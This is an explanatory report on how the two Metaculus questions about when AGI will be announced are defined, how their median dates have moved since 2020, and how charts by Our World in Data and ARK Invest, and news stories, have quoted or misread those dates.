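# How Metaculus forecasts of AGI dates are quoted in media, policy and advocacy

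## The two Metaculus questions on AGI and the dates they have given

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast future events and are scored for accuracy. Since 2020 it has hosted two questions about when developers will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. The site combines users' answers into one date for each question. Those dates now appear in charts, news stories, essays, career advice, company papers and government documents, often as the year in which "forecasters" expect AGI. Whether such a quotation is accurate depends on which question the writer used, which number they took from the page, and when they took it.

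### The site and its forecasters

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched Metaculus in 2015. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of AI and other disruptive technologies. Anyone can sign up and enter a forecast, as Metaculus explains in *Less Noise, More Truth*. Users stake no money, but compete for places on leaderboards, medals, and cash prizes in tournaments. Metaculus therefore differs from a prediction market, where people set a price by buying and selling shares in an outcome. It also differs from a survey of AI researchers, because its users are self-selected and need no knowledge of AI. Metaculus describes its crowd as "often inspired by altruistic causes" and names AI among its main subjects.

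Metaculus says the arrival of AGI is among its most-cited questions. It also reports that events its users give a 70% chance happen roughly 70% of the time. That record comes from questions whose answers are known, and neither AGI question has an answer yet, so nobody can score the crowd's forecasts on them.

The figure people quote is the community prediction, a continually updated combination of Metaculus users' forecasts. On a question about a date, each user enters a probability distribution over possible dates. Metaculus combines these distributions, giving more weight to recent forecasts and excluding bots by default. The headline date is the median of the combined distribution.

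About 1,800 people have forecast on the easier of the two AGI questions and about 1,900 on the harder one, according to the latest copy of Metaculus's question list, dating from between July and October 2026. These totals are large for a forecasting site, but they overstate how many people influence the date on any given day. Metaculus ranks the standing forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√n. If all 1,800 forecasts were still standing, the newest 200 would carry about nine-tenths of the weight. Someone who entered a date in 2021 and never updated it is still counted in the total but has almost no effect on the median.

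### What would count as AGI

Anthony (2020), whom the site lists by that one name, posted the weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on Metaculus as question 3479 on 18 January 2020. Its full text survives in a circulating copy mislabelled as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), but the wording is Metaculus's own. According to the question's introduction, published surveys of experts disagreed wildly, and in one of them the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 2040 to well past 2100. Anthony hoped that the Metaculus crowd could narrow the range.

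Question 5121, the strong question, opened seven months later, on 23 August 2020, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). OpenAI had published its language model GPT-3 that May, so no forecast on the strong question can predate it. This matters for a chart by the investment firm ARK Invest.

Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when it has been answered. The criteria of the strong question also appear on Manifold, a prediction market site that runs a market on the same event: Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces them in an older wording. Side by side, the two sets of conditions come to this:

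| | Weak question (3479) | Strong question (5121) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for text-only chat | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask hard questions to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, across many academic and professional subjects |
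| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting only the first answer |
| Action | Learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions, with suitable robot hardware |
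| Human yardstick | A typical college-educated person could do all of it easily | At least some people could do each part |

Both questions require a single system to complete every task. A chatbot with a separate chess-style game player attached would not qualify, because the system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report on its progress in the game or the assembly. To prevent cramming, the weak question also requires that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams.

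The clearest difference between the questions is that only the strong one requires a robot, because the system must assemble a model Ferrari. Software alone could in principle meet every condition of the weak question. The strong question's Turing test is also much harder, since the judges are instructed to try to expose the machine. Neither set of conditions matches what most people mean by AGI. A system could meet all four weak conditions and be unable to do an ordinary office job, while one that did most office jobs well would still fail the strong question if it could not put the model car together.

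Both questions resolve to the first date on which a talk, press release, paper or other report available to the general public describes the system and its capabilities. A system that a company has built but kept secret does not count until someone describes it publicly. The median is therefore a forecast of when AGI will be publicly announced, which may be later than when it first exists.

The date also doesn't have to be the day anyone recognises the achievement. The criteria refer to a system "subsequently judged to satisfy" them, so a panel could decide in one year that a paper from the year before had described the system that met them. The text is not fully specific about how much that paper must have said about, for instance, *Montezuma's Revenge*.

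To settle either question, developers can demonstrate the system directly or make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria, without a demonstration. Disputes over the weak question go to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses in good faith. The strong question has a similar committee of three, whose vote can settle the question on its own. Only Metaculus administrators can formally close a question. Metaculus compares the criteria to "a legal contract". Introductory material provides context, but the criteria take precedence if the two conflict.

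A writer who reports "the Metaculus forecast for AGI" could mean either of two questions, whose names have caused confusion from the start. The title of the weak question originally referred to "an artificial general intelligence", without the word "weakly". The strong question was added with almost the same title, plus a bracketed note that this was a stronger operationalization, meaning a stricter set of tests for the same idea. Metaculus later changed both titles, so that one now refers to the first "weakly general AI" and the other to the first "general AI", but both web addresses still contain the old phrase. Metaculus also runs a follow-up question about how long superintelligence will take to arrive after "a (weak) AGI".

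The strong question's criteria have also become slightly easier to meet. The older wording on Manifold required a system to average 90% on the exam-style questions and score at least 75% in every subject. Metaculus had removed the 75% minimum by 15 March 2026, when Longterm Wiki copied the question for its *Metaculus AGI Question*. Readers could also mistake Manifold's forecast for the Metaculus community prediction, because Manifold's market uses the question's title and criteria. Its figure, an expected year of about 2036 in one copy, comes from Manifold's own traders.

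### What a median date and a 25% date are

A forecast of when something will happen is a spread of chances over many years. The median date is the date by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. The 25% date is the earlier date by which it gives a 25% chance. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster divides up the chances of an announcement like this:

| When the announcement comes | Chance | Running total |
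|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 15% | 25% |
| 2028 to 2030 | 25% | 50% |
| 2031 to 2036 | 25% | 75% |
| 2037 to 2100 | 20% | 95% |
| After 2100, or never | 5% | 100% |

The running total reaches 25% at the end of 2027, which is the 25% date, and 50% at the end of 2030, which is the median date. The forecaster gives an even chance that the announcement comes after 2030 and one chance in four that it comes after 2036, so it would be wrong to say that this forecaster "expects AGI in 2030". The most likely year in the table is 2027, with 15%, while each year from 2028 to 2030 gets a little over 8%. The median also does not depend on how far the late possibilities stretch. If the forecaster had spread the 20% in the fifth row evenly and then moved all of it to the 2090s, the median would stay at the end of 2030, but the average date would move about five years later.

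Metaculus prints the median first, followed by the 25% and 75% dates in brackets. The bracket covers the middle half of the probability, so it is much narrower than the 95% range common in scientific papers. In December 2024 the strong question's median was 1 January 2032, and the bracket ran from July 2027 to April 2043, a span of nearly sixteen years. It extended about four and a half years before the median and more than eleven years after it. Of the total probability, 2.7% lay beyond 2199, where the scale ends.

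### The dates so far

Most of the readings below come from copies of the two question pages made on different days. The weak question's page is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The earliest readings come from a 2023 news story in The Decoder, a technology news site, which compared that spring's dates with those of a year before. Its figure for early 2020 is approximate. The March 2026 readings are second-hand, from copies that the Longterm Wiki keeps, but they are consistent with the Metaculus pages from before and after. The 25% date is in brackets where a copy included it.

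| Date of reading | Weak question: median (25% date) | Strong question: median (25% date) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 (10 September 2025) | 1 January 2032 (26 July 2027) | Metaculus (weak), Metaculus (strong) |
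| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 (10 October 2026) | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (28 December 2025) | – | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (9 January 2026) | July 2032 (28 November 2027) | Metaculus (weak), Metaculus (strong) |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (13 October 2028) | Anthony |
| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | September 2032 on the 15th, August 2032 on the 20th | Longterm Wiki (weak), Longterm Wiki (strong) |
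| Mid-2026 | 23 June 2028 (11 November 2026) | February 2033 (20 March 2029) | Metaculus |
| July to October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026) | 8 November 2030 (26 March 2028) | Metaculus |

The largest drop came before the spring of 2023. Within a single year, the weak median fell by almost seventeen years and the strong median by more than twenty-five. Since then the dates have moved in both directions. The strong median was April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 eight months later, so a writer who looked it up in February and published in October would have been off by more than three years. The year 2033 matches the pages from late October 2025 and mid-2026, but not those from August 2025 or March 2026. The December 2024 median was 1 January 2032, so a writer could correctly round it to either "by the end of 2031" or "2032".

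From December 2024 to mid-2026, the median on the weak AGI question moved from December 2026 to June 2028. It slipped by about as much time as had passed, so the forecast date stayed about two years away. "About two years away" would therefore have been a fair summary at any point in that period, while any specific year went out of date.

In December 2024, the forecast for the weak question gave a 25% chance of an announcement by 10 September 2025. That date passed with the question still open. This is consistent with a well-calibrated forecast, for which such 25% dates should pass without an announcement three times in four.

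In the latest copy, from between July and October 2026, both questions are unresolved and still have live forecasts. July is the more likely month, because the weak question's 25% date in that copy is 23 September 2026, and forecasters rarely leave a quarter of their probability on dates that have passed. The strong question's median is November 2030, more than two years earlier than in the mid-2026 copy, and the weak question's median is September 2027, almost ten months earlier.

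## Charts by Our World in Data and ARK Invest

The main chart in *AI timelines* (2023), published by Our World in Data, a website that presents data and research on global problems, shows the strong question's median beside the answers of 812 AI experts. Max Roser, the site's founder, took the median from November 2022, when it stood at 2040. He reported it correctly and with caveats, but the chart stayed in circulation long after the median had moved. In January 2024 the investment firm ARK Invest published its own chart from Metaculus data, in which the expected wait for AGI falls from 80 years to 8. It starts from a figure that the strong question cannot have produced, and the median did not follow the chart's projection.

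### What Roser combined

Roser counts the forecasts of 1,128 people. Of these, 812 are AI experts who answered one of three surveys, led by Katja Grace, Baobao Zhang and Ross Gruetzemacher, and 315 are Metaculus users. The last is Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who estimated the arrival of "transformative AI" from trends in the computing power used to train AI systems. The chart marks each expert's forecast separately, at the year by which that person gave human-level AI a 50% chance. The 315 Metaculus users, more than a quarter of the total, share one combined forecast.

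These groups answered at different times and had different events in mind:

| Forecasters | When they answered | What they forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Grace's 356 experts | June to August 2022 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Zhang's experts | Mostly September and October 2019 | Machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them |
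| Gruetzemacher's experts | Summer 2018 | AI systems can collectively do 99% of the tasks people are paid for, at or above the level of a typical human |
| 315 Metaculus users | November 2022 | Someone publicly announces a single system that meets the strong question's criteria |
| Cotra | 2020, updated in 2022 | An AI system with an impact as profound as the Industrial Revolution becomes possible and affordable |

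Only the Metaculus users were forecasting an announcement. Survey respondents estimated when machines would be able to do the work, whether or not anyone had used them for it, and Zhang and Gruetzemacher explicitly allowed many systems to share the work.

Cotra's first median was 2050, and the 2022 update moved it to 2040, the same year as the Metaculus forecast. Roser points out that Cotra's system would change the world far more than the one Metaculus users had in mind. People who expect the less transformative system in 2040 should presumably expect the more transformative one later, so the two forecasts disagree, although a reader could easily take the matching dates as independent support for 2040.

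The wording of the question alone can shift these dates by decades. In an earlier edition of the Grace survey, experts who read the definition in the table gave an average date of 2061 for a 50% chance. A small group answered a logically similar question about machines taking over every occupation, and their average was 2138. This 77-year difference is far larger than the gap between the Metaculus median and the middle date of any survey on the chart.

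Timing may also partly explain the crowd's earlier date. If Grace's survey supplied 356 of the 812 experts, the other 456 answered between 2018 and March 2020, before GPT-3, while the Metaculus forecast came after it. But timing cannot fully explain the difference, because half of Grace's experts gave a date later than 2061, and they answered only months before Roser wrote.

Roser tells readers that the Metaculus forecasters are not AI experts, and defends including them by arguing that groups can make surprisingly accurate forecasts when they have good incentives and feedback. Metaculus users have not yet had such feedback on AGI itself. Roser also warns that the definitions differ "very much" between the studies. An endnote refers readers to the weak question as a separate forecast, which makes it clear that the 2040 date comes from the strong question.

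The labels are less precise than the text. Roser's title refers to what "experts in artificial intelligence" expect, and the chart's file name refers to when "experts" expect AGI. Anyone who sees only the labels will think the 315 Metaculus users are experts.

Roser also gives inconsistent figures for how fast the forecast was moving. His main text says that the Metaculus date came forward by about a decade in the spring of 2022, but the endnote to that sentence has the median falling eighteen years, from 2058 in March to 2040 in July. The 2058 figure is close to the mid-2057 date that The Decoder gave for that spring. Readers of the endnote had good reason to suspect that the 2040 date might change too.

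### What happened to the caveats

Singularity Hub, a technology news site, republished Roser's article in December 2022. The current version at Our World in Data is dated 7 February 2023. That same day, Aldred (2023), in *[Our World in Data] AI timelines*, posted the chart to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money. The post also included Roser's two conclusions, that experts disagree widely and that most of them nonetheless expect transformative AI within 50 years. The excerpt mentions the 315 forecasters "from the Metaculus platform" but leaves out both caveats, which come earlier in the article. Aldred linked to the original, so readers could find them there.

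The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting, republished nearly the whole text that month as *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023). This version keeps the caveats that Metaculus forecasters are not AI experts and that definitions differ. But the Forum added four bullet points at the top that mention only "experts". According to one bullet point, 90% find it plausible that the AI transformation could happen within 100 years. In the article, 90% is the share of the 356 people in Grace's survey who gave human-level AI at least an even chance within the century, which is a stronger claim than finding it plausible.

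The Forum also dropped the endnotes and the appendix. The main text still includes the Grace survey's definition, but it leaves out the definitions that Zhang, Gruetzemacher and Cotra used, the reference to the weak question, and any mention of the fall from 2058 to 2040. The republished text still refers readers to more details "in the appendix", which is missing.

In October 2024 a volunteer uploaded the chart to Wikimedia Commons, the image library that Wikipedia draws on, and editors have since added it to the English and German Wikipedias. The Commons description quotes the same passage from Roser's *When do experts expect Artificial General Intelligence* that Aldred chose, without either caveat. Aldred and the description's writer probably both chose the passage because it directly explains the chart. Roser's warning about definitions comes immediately before it, and the one about the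 forecasters' lack of AI expertise comes several paragraphs earlier, so copying from the explanation onward omits both.

By then the chart's date was much later than the Metaculus median. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023), posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 24 March 2023, put the strong question's median about ten years away, around 2033. That was six and a half weeks after the date on Roser's article. Later that spring the median was October 2031. Every reading since has fallen between 2030 and 2033, seven to ten years earlier than the chart's date.

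Our World in Data has not revised the figure. Roser's text still gives 2040, which is accurate because it describes this as the forecast "at the time of writing, in November 2022". Treating the chart as a current forecast makes AGI look further away than Metaculus users think it is, the opposite of the exaggeration that critics of AGI dates usually worry about.

### ARK's fall from 80 years to 8

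The tenth slide of ARK Invest's annual research report, *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), is titled "AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated". It appears in a chapter by Brett Winton, ARK's chief futurist. The chapter also forecasts that AI and other new technologies could account for more than 60% of the value of the world's stock markets by 2030, up from 16%. ARK manages funds that invest in these technologies, so it has a commercial interest in AGI looking close.

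The slide plots the expected number of years until someone launches a general AI system, a format that the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours also uses in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. ARK labels five values, 80, 50, 34, 18 and 8 years, and marks the launches of four AI systems. It does not print a date beside each value, but the values and launches run in the same order. Pairing them that way, and adding each wait to the date of its launch, gives these calendar dates:

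| ARK's figure | Launch or period | Implied date of AGI | Metaculus record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | Average before GPT-3, early 2020 | About 2100 | Weak median about 2050; strong question not yet open |
| 50 years | GPT-3, May 2020 | About 2070 | Strong question not yet open |
| 34 years | Google's conversational system LaMDA 2, May 2022 | About 2056 | Strong median 2058 in March 2022, 2040 in July |
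| 18 years | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Late 2040 | Strong median 2040 |
| 8 years | GPT-4, March 2023, or ARK's data, January 2024 | 2031 or early 2032 | Strong median October 2031 in spring 2023, 1 January 2032 in December 2024 |

The last three figures are well supported. The 18-year figure agrees with Roser's reading from the same month, and the 8-year figure agrees with the readings before and after January 2024.

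However, the launches are a poor guide to what moved the forecast. The median had already reached 2040 by July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, and was still there in November. ChatGPT therefore cannot have caused the fall from 34 years to 18, although its label is near the lower figure. It could have contributed to the next fall, which was mostly over by late March 2023, ten days after the release of GPT-4.

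As for the 80 years, ARK Invest describes the benchmark in a footnote as a single system passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test and a broad test of knowledge and logic, and assembling a model car. This matches the strong question except that it omits the programming test. ARK Invest adds that the green lines on the chart are "derived estimates" for the strong version, based on forecasts for a weaker benchmark.

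ARK must have derived at least the part of the line before 23 August 2020 in this way, because Metaculus opened the strong question on that date. Anthony's weak question, the only one available before GPT-3, opened on 18 January 2020, so ARK's "Pre GPT-3 average" can draw on only a little over four months of forecasts. The chart's axis starts in 2019, when neither question existed.

According to The Decoder's figures, the weak median in early 2020 was about 2050, or 30 years away. ARK's conversion raised this to 80 years. The slide gives no formula, but ARK must have added 50 years, multiplied by about 2.7, or done something in between.

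Later forecasts can be used to convert one question's date into the other's in several ways, with different results. In spring 2022 the strong median was about 15 years after the weak one, and about 1.7 times as far away. A year later it was less than 6 years after the weak median, but about 3.1 times as far away. Adding the two differences to a weak forecast of 30 years gives 45 and 36 years, and multiplying it by the two ratios gives 52 and 93. ARK's figure of 80 years is inside that range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any figure ARK might have chosen.

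Metaculus users do not seem to have a settled view of the gap. In a comment on Chris_Leong's post, Christopher King noted that another Metaculus question put the time between weak AGI and superintelligence at 42.6 months, although the strong median was then about eight years after the weak one. Another commenter replied that the criteria differ. King answered that superintelligence should still take at least as long to arrive as the strong system, presumably because a superintelligence could pass the strong question's tests. The discrepancy is now smaller. In the latest Metaculus list, the superintelligence figure is 28.1 months, while the weak and strong medians are 38 months apart. Different people answer each question, and medians from separate questions need not add up exactly. Still, ARK could not have found a reliable way on the site to convert between weak and strong dates.

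The origin of the 50 is less certain. If ARK took it when GPT-3 was announced, it must also be derived. If ARK took it in the autumn of 2020 or later, it could be a real median from the strong question. One clue suggests that it was derived. The pseudonymous writer gwern, looking at a plot of the strong question's history under Chris_Leong's post, saw the predicted year drift upwards throughout 2021. If the median had begun near 2070 and drifted up, it would have had to drop by more than twelve years to reach 2058 in March 2022, before that spring's well-known fall was over. That is possible, but it would be a large drop for a few months.

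Without the 80, the chart falls from 50 to 8, or from 34 to 8 using only the figures that clearly match the strong question. Both falls are large, but the tenfold fall that makes the slide so striking depends on a conversion that nobody outside ARK can check.

### How others used ARK's figures

ARK was already publicising the shrinking wait in May 2022, when Winton posted on Twitter that the estimated time to AGI had fallen by 60% to 70% in two months, according to *Cathie Wood trolled for her tweet on general AI* on the investment news site TipRanks. The article attributes the fall to "chaotic macroeconomic conditions", but it is unclear how these would have caused it, and TipRanks may have misread the tweet.

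The percentage doesn't fit the strong question either. A fall of that size from the March 2022 median of 2058 would have put AGI between about 2033 and 2037, but the median in July was 2040. The weak question is a more likely source, though the strong question's median could have dipped in May and then recovered.

ARK's chief executive, Cathie Wood, replied to Winton that within 6 to 12 years, breakthroughs in AGI could raise GDP growth from 3–5% a year to 30–50%. The Deep Dive's *Another wrong call in the making* (2022) reproduces her tweet. Twitter users mocked the growth figures, but nobody in the replies that The Deep Dive collected asked where the estimate of the time to AGI came from.

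Later articles repeated the 2024 slide's claims without its footnote. *ARK Invest's Big Ideas for 2024*, published by the trading company CMC Markets, repeats that AI is accelerating faster than forecasters anticipated and presents this as an observation in ARK's report. *AGI forecasts drop from 80 years to under 10 years since 2019*, by Salis, has the same numbers, launches and two projections as ARK's slide but names neither ARK nor Metaculus. It says that forecasters placed AGI eighty years away "in 2019", a date Salis probably took from the left end of ARK's axis. ARK had calculated the eighty-year figure from a few months of forecasts on the weak question, which Metaculus had not yet asked in 2019, but Salis presents it as what forecasters in general believed that year.

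### What it means for the "forecast error" to continue

To the right of the 8, ARK drew two projections, labelled "If forecast is well-tuned" and "If forecast error continues". The word "error" is premature, because forecasters have made an error only if their forecast differs from what happens, and AGI had not been announced. ARK had measured how much forecasters had revised their predictions.

Both lines use the same arithmetic. Suppose the median forecast date for AGI is W years away, and forecasters move it earlier by r years each year. The wait then shrinks by 1 + r years annually, one year because time passes and r because of the revision, and reaches zero after W/(1 + r) years. In the well-tuned case r is zero, so a wait of 8 years in January 2024 puts AGI in January 2032.

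If the error continues, r is positive, and the result depends on how one measures the past trend. ARK used a logarithmic scale, on which a straight line means that the wait for AGI shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, rather than by a fixed number of years as on an ordinary scale. ARK gives no formula or end date for the projection, but its five figures are enough for both calculations. A wait that shrinks by a fixed percentage never reaches zero, so the last column shows when it would fall to one year, the bottom of ARK's scale.

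| Start of the trend | AGI arrives, if the wait loses the same number of years annually | Wait falls to one year, if it loses the same percentage annually |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years, early 2020 | June 2024 | Mid-2027 |
| 50 years, May 2020 | September 2024 | Early 2028 |
| 34 years, May 2022 | July 2024 | May 2026 |
| 18 years, November 2022 | November 2024 | October 2026 |

The same five numbers can therefore yield AGI dates anywhere from five months after ARK's report to around the end of the decade. The forecasters' own median at the time was January 2032, and ARK could have drawn its line even if no forecaster believed any of the dates in the table.

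All four dates in the middle column passed with the strong question still open. The percentage version asks more patience of its critics, but later medians can test it. Starting from the 80 years, the wait shrinks by about 46% a year. By January 2025 it should have been down to 4.4 years, with a median in the spring of 2029. The median in December 2024 was 1 January 2032, almost exactly where it had been when ARK made the slide. Here is how the two projections compare with later readings:

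| Date of reading | Wait if the date stays fixed | Wait if it shrinks by 46% a year | Wait on Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| December 2024 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| February 2025 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| August 2025 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| Late October 2025 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| February 2026 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| July to October 2026 | about 5.4 | about 1.6 | about 4.2 |

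The February 2026 figure uses a median of April 2033, from a copy the Longterm Wiki made on 26 February. The low reading in February 2025, when Metaculus showed April 2030, came closest to the steeper projection, but the wait was still about a year longer than projected. The median has since moved later and then earlier again. The latest wait is shorter than the fixed date would imply, but still more than twice as long as under the steeper projection.

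### The Halloween extrapolation

Under Chris_Leong's post of March 2023, a commenter called Gabe M had already tried this with the same question, and showed the working. Gabe M plotted the strong question's predicted year against the date of each prediction and fitted a straight line, which fell by 5.5 predicted years per calendar year. Gabe M then extended the line to find the day on which forecasters would predict that AGI arrives that same day, and got 9 October 2025.

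The result was fragile. Gabe M's first download of the data had given a slope of 6.5 and a crossing in June 2025, and a fresh download moved the crossing by four months. The line also fitted the most recent forecasts badly. Extended back from the crossing, it implies a median of about 2040 in March 2023, when the actual median was around 2033. Starting from the actual median and keeping the slope of 5.5 would have moved the predicted date of AGI forward to about October 2024.

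After gwern remarked on the sharp turn in the data, Gabe M repeated the calculation using only predictions from 2022 onwards. The forecast date was now moving 16 years earlier per year, so the wait for AGI was shrinking by 17 years annually. With AGI ten years away, that left about seven months, which put its arrival on Halloween 2023. Gabe M reported this date with an ellipsis and did not claim to believe it. It is most useful as an example of what the method can produce. Both Halloween 2023 and 9 October 2025 have passed, and about two weeks after the second date, the strong median was June 2033.

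Another commenter, dsj, pointed out that the choice of model can determine the conclusion in advance, which was the main fault on the evidence available that day. A straight line assumes a steady fall, but dsj thought the same points could show one steep update in early 2022, followed by a flat or slowly declining stretch with a lot of noise. Roser's figures for 2022 fit that description, with 2058 in March and 2040 in both July and November. A second drop followed within months, but two drops separated by a flat stretch give no reason to expect a third at a predictable time.

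Extrapolation also becomes more misleading the more completely forecasters correct their mistakes. Suppose they realise that their predicted dates were far too late and correct the whole error in one month. The best forecast of their next revision is then zero, because no error remains. But a line fitted to the data extends the correction as a steep trend and implies that AGI will arrive almost immediately.

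### Why a falling forecast can still be evidence of bias

The extrapolators started from a sound idea. A forecaster who expects to raise the chance of AGI by 2030 from 40% to 60% next month already has a reason to raise it today. If forecasters use what they know, their future revisions should be unpredictable, and a long run of revisions in one direction suggests they are reacting too slowly. An anonymous commenter on Chris_Leong's post summarised the argument as advice to "update all the way", under which people who knew about GPT-3 in 2020 should have anticipated GPT-4 and moved their dates then.

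The fall is even more notable because forecasts should usually move later as time passes without an AGI announcement or other news, since the earliest possible dates drop out. The example forecast in the previous section had 10% on 2026 and a median at the end of 2030. If 2026 ends without an announcement and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median moves to March 2032, more than a year later. ARK's "well-tuned" line, on which the date never moves, therefore already assumes a steady supply of encouraging news. A fall from 2058 to 2031 within about a year means that forecasters found that year's news very encouraging, or that they had underrated what came before it.

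There is some support for the second explanation. gwern could not see why the forecast dates had moved later during 2021, a year with plenty of research showing that larger models worked better. If forecasters had ignored those results and then updated abruptly in 2022, the plot would look much like this one. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a similar lag among AI experts. In 2023, the commenter wrote, experts predicted that AI would not be able to do simple Python programming until 2025, though it probably already could. The commenter expected the next survey to give earlier dates again.

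The anonymous LessWrong commenter disagreed with "update all the way", arguing that most people could not try these systems until companies released them. Until then, they had only announcements to go on, and IBM's Watson had been announced with just as much hype before it disappointed. On this view, forecasters who waited for public access were being reasonable given the evidence they had.

The record is also too short to show that the median tends to move in one direction. Most of the strong question's fall came in two bursts, in the spring of 2022 and in the months after November. If each burst had been equally likely to go up or down, both would have moved in the same direction half the time. Since January 2024, the median has moved both up and down.

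Even if the crowd does lag, a run of revisions is much better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size. A reader who suspected a lag in January 2024 and subtracted a year from the median would have predicted AGI in early 2031, close to the latest median of November 2030. A reader who extended ARK's percentage trend would have expected forecasters to be predicting AGI in spring 2028 by now.

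## News stories that reported the dates

Major news outlets rarely, if ever, quote the Metaculus dates for AGI. Searches by name for The Economist, the New York Times, the Guardian, TIME, Vox and the New Yorker found no story that gives the date from either question. The only news report found was from The Decoder, a specialist site, in spring 2023. Singularity Hub and the World Economic Forum carried the 2040 date only by republishing Roser's article.

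The search did not cover the Financial Times, Fortune or Nature, and a web search can easily miss a figure deep inside a paywalled story. It may therefore have missed some quotations in large outlets, though it would probably have picked up a regular habit of quoting Metaculus. One story is too few to show which mistakes reporters usually make. The search found no story that treated the dates sceptically.

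### "Human-like AI by 2026"

The Decoder headlined its story "Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026". The date was the weak question's median at the time, January 2026. Further down, The Decoder gives October 2031, almost six years later, for the strong question and explains that this one is harder and involves robotics. Readers who saw only the headline got the earlier date without the word "weak", which first appears in the opening sentence.

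The story describes the tests in its own words, and some of them differ a lot from the criteria:

| Test | The Decoder's description | The criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: overall scope | All the tasks that a typical college graduate can easily perform | Four tasks, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily perform |
| Weak: conversation and language | No mention | A text-only Turing test and at least 90% on Winograd schemas |
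| Weak: mathematics | Solve the SAT section from a picture "without explicit training" | Reach the 75th percentile from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
| Weak: video game | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* | The same, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play |
| Weak: explanation | Explain how it works | Explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or report on its progress in the game |
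| Strong: robotics | Assemble a car from a demonstration or written instructions | Assemble a 1:8 scale model car, or something equivalent, from written instructions |
| Strong: knowledge and programming | Expertise in various domains and "challenging intelligence tests" | Average at least 90% on exam-style questions and solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems |

The most serious error is in the first row, where the story reverses the criterion. The question lists tasks that a graduate can do, but the story reported that the list includes everything a graduate can easily do. A system that met the story's criterion could book a holiday, proofread a letter and learn to use an unfamiliar spreadsheet, none of which the weak question requires. Readers would reasonably have concluded that forecasters expected something close to an artificial office worker by January 2026.

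The slip about the car also makes the test sound harder than it is, since building a full-sized car is much harder than building a model. Saying that the system must explain "how it works" has the same effect, because a program could explain why it chose answer C on an exam without any insight into its own workings.

The story is otherwise careful. It treats the two questions separately, correctly says that both concern a public announcement, and notes that a single system must have all the skills. It also says that Metaculus is open to anyone.

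It gives no range and doesn't say that each date is a median, so it uses "predicts" where the forecast gives only an even chance by that date. The range would have been wide. Around the turn of 2025, when 1,581 people had forecast on the weak question, Anthony's question page showed a median of 14 October 2026 and a middle half running from 1 September 2025 to 8 May 2029.

The weak question was still open after January 2026, and by March its median was April 2028. Half of all median dates should pass without the event, so this alone does not make the 2023 forecast a bad one. But a reader who remembers the headline would reasonably think Metaculus had been wrong, because "predicts human-like AI by 2026" omits the 50% chance that it would not arrive by then.

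### When the forecast fell, and who moved it

The Decoder reports that the weak median had been October 2042 "about a year ago". It suggests that recent advances, especially in language models, probably caused the drop to January 2026, and then mentions GPT-4, which was only weeks old. But most of the drop happened well before GPT-4 came out. According to *Measuring AGI*, on the technology and politics website Transpolitica, the median was already October 2028 in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. Fourteen of the almost seventeen years had therefore been lost by then. The median was still 2028 on 31 October 2022, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

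Language models may still be the explanation, but the likely ones are from the spring of 2022. The Economist's *Huge “foundation models” are turbo-charging AI progress* (2022) describes two of them. In early April Google released PaLM, which outperformed GPT-3 on several measures and could explain jokes. In May its subsidiary DeepMind presented Gato, which could generate text, play video games and control a robotic arm. Gato looks especially relevant because the weak question requires a single system that can both converse and play a game. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that either model moved the forecast.

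The later part of the drop, though small in calendar years, cut the expected wait by more than half, from a little over six years in June 2022 to less than three by the following spring.

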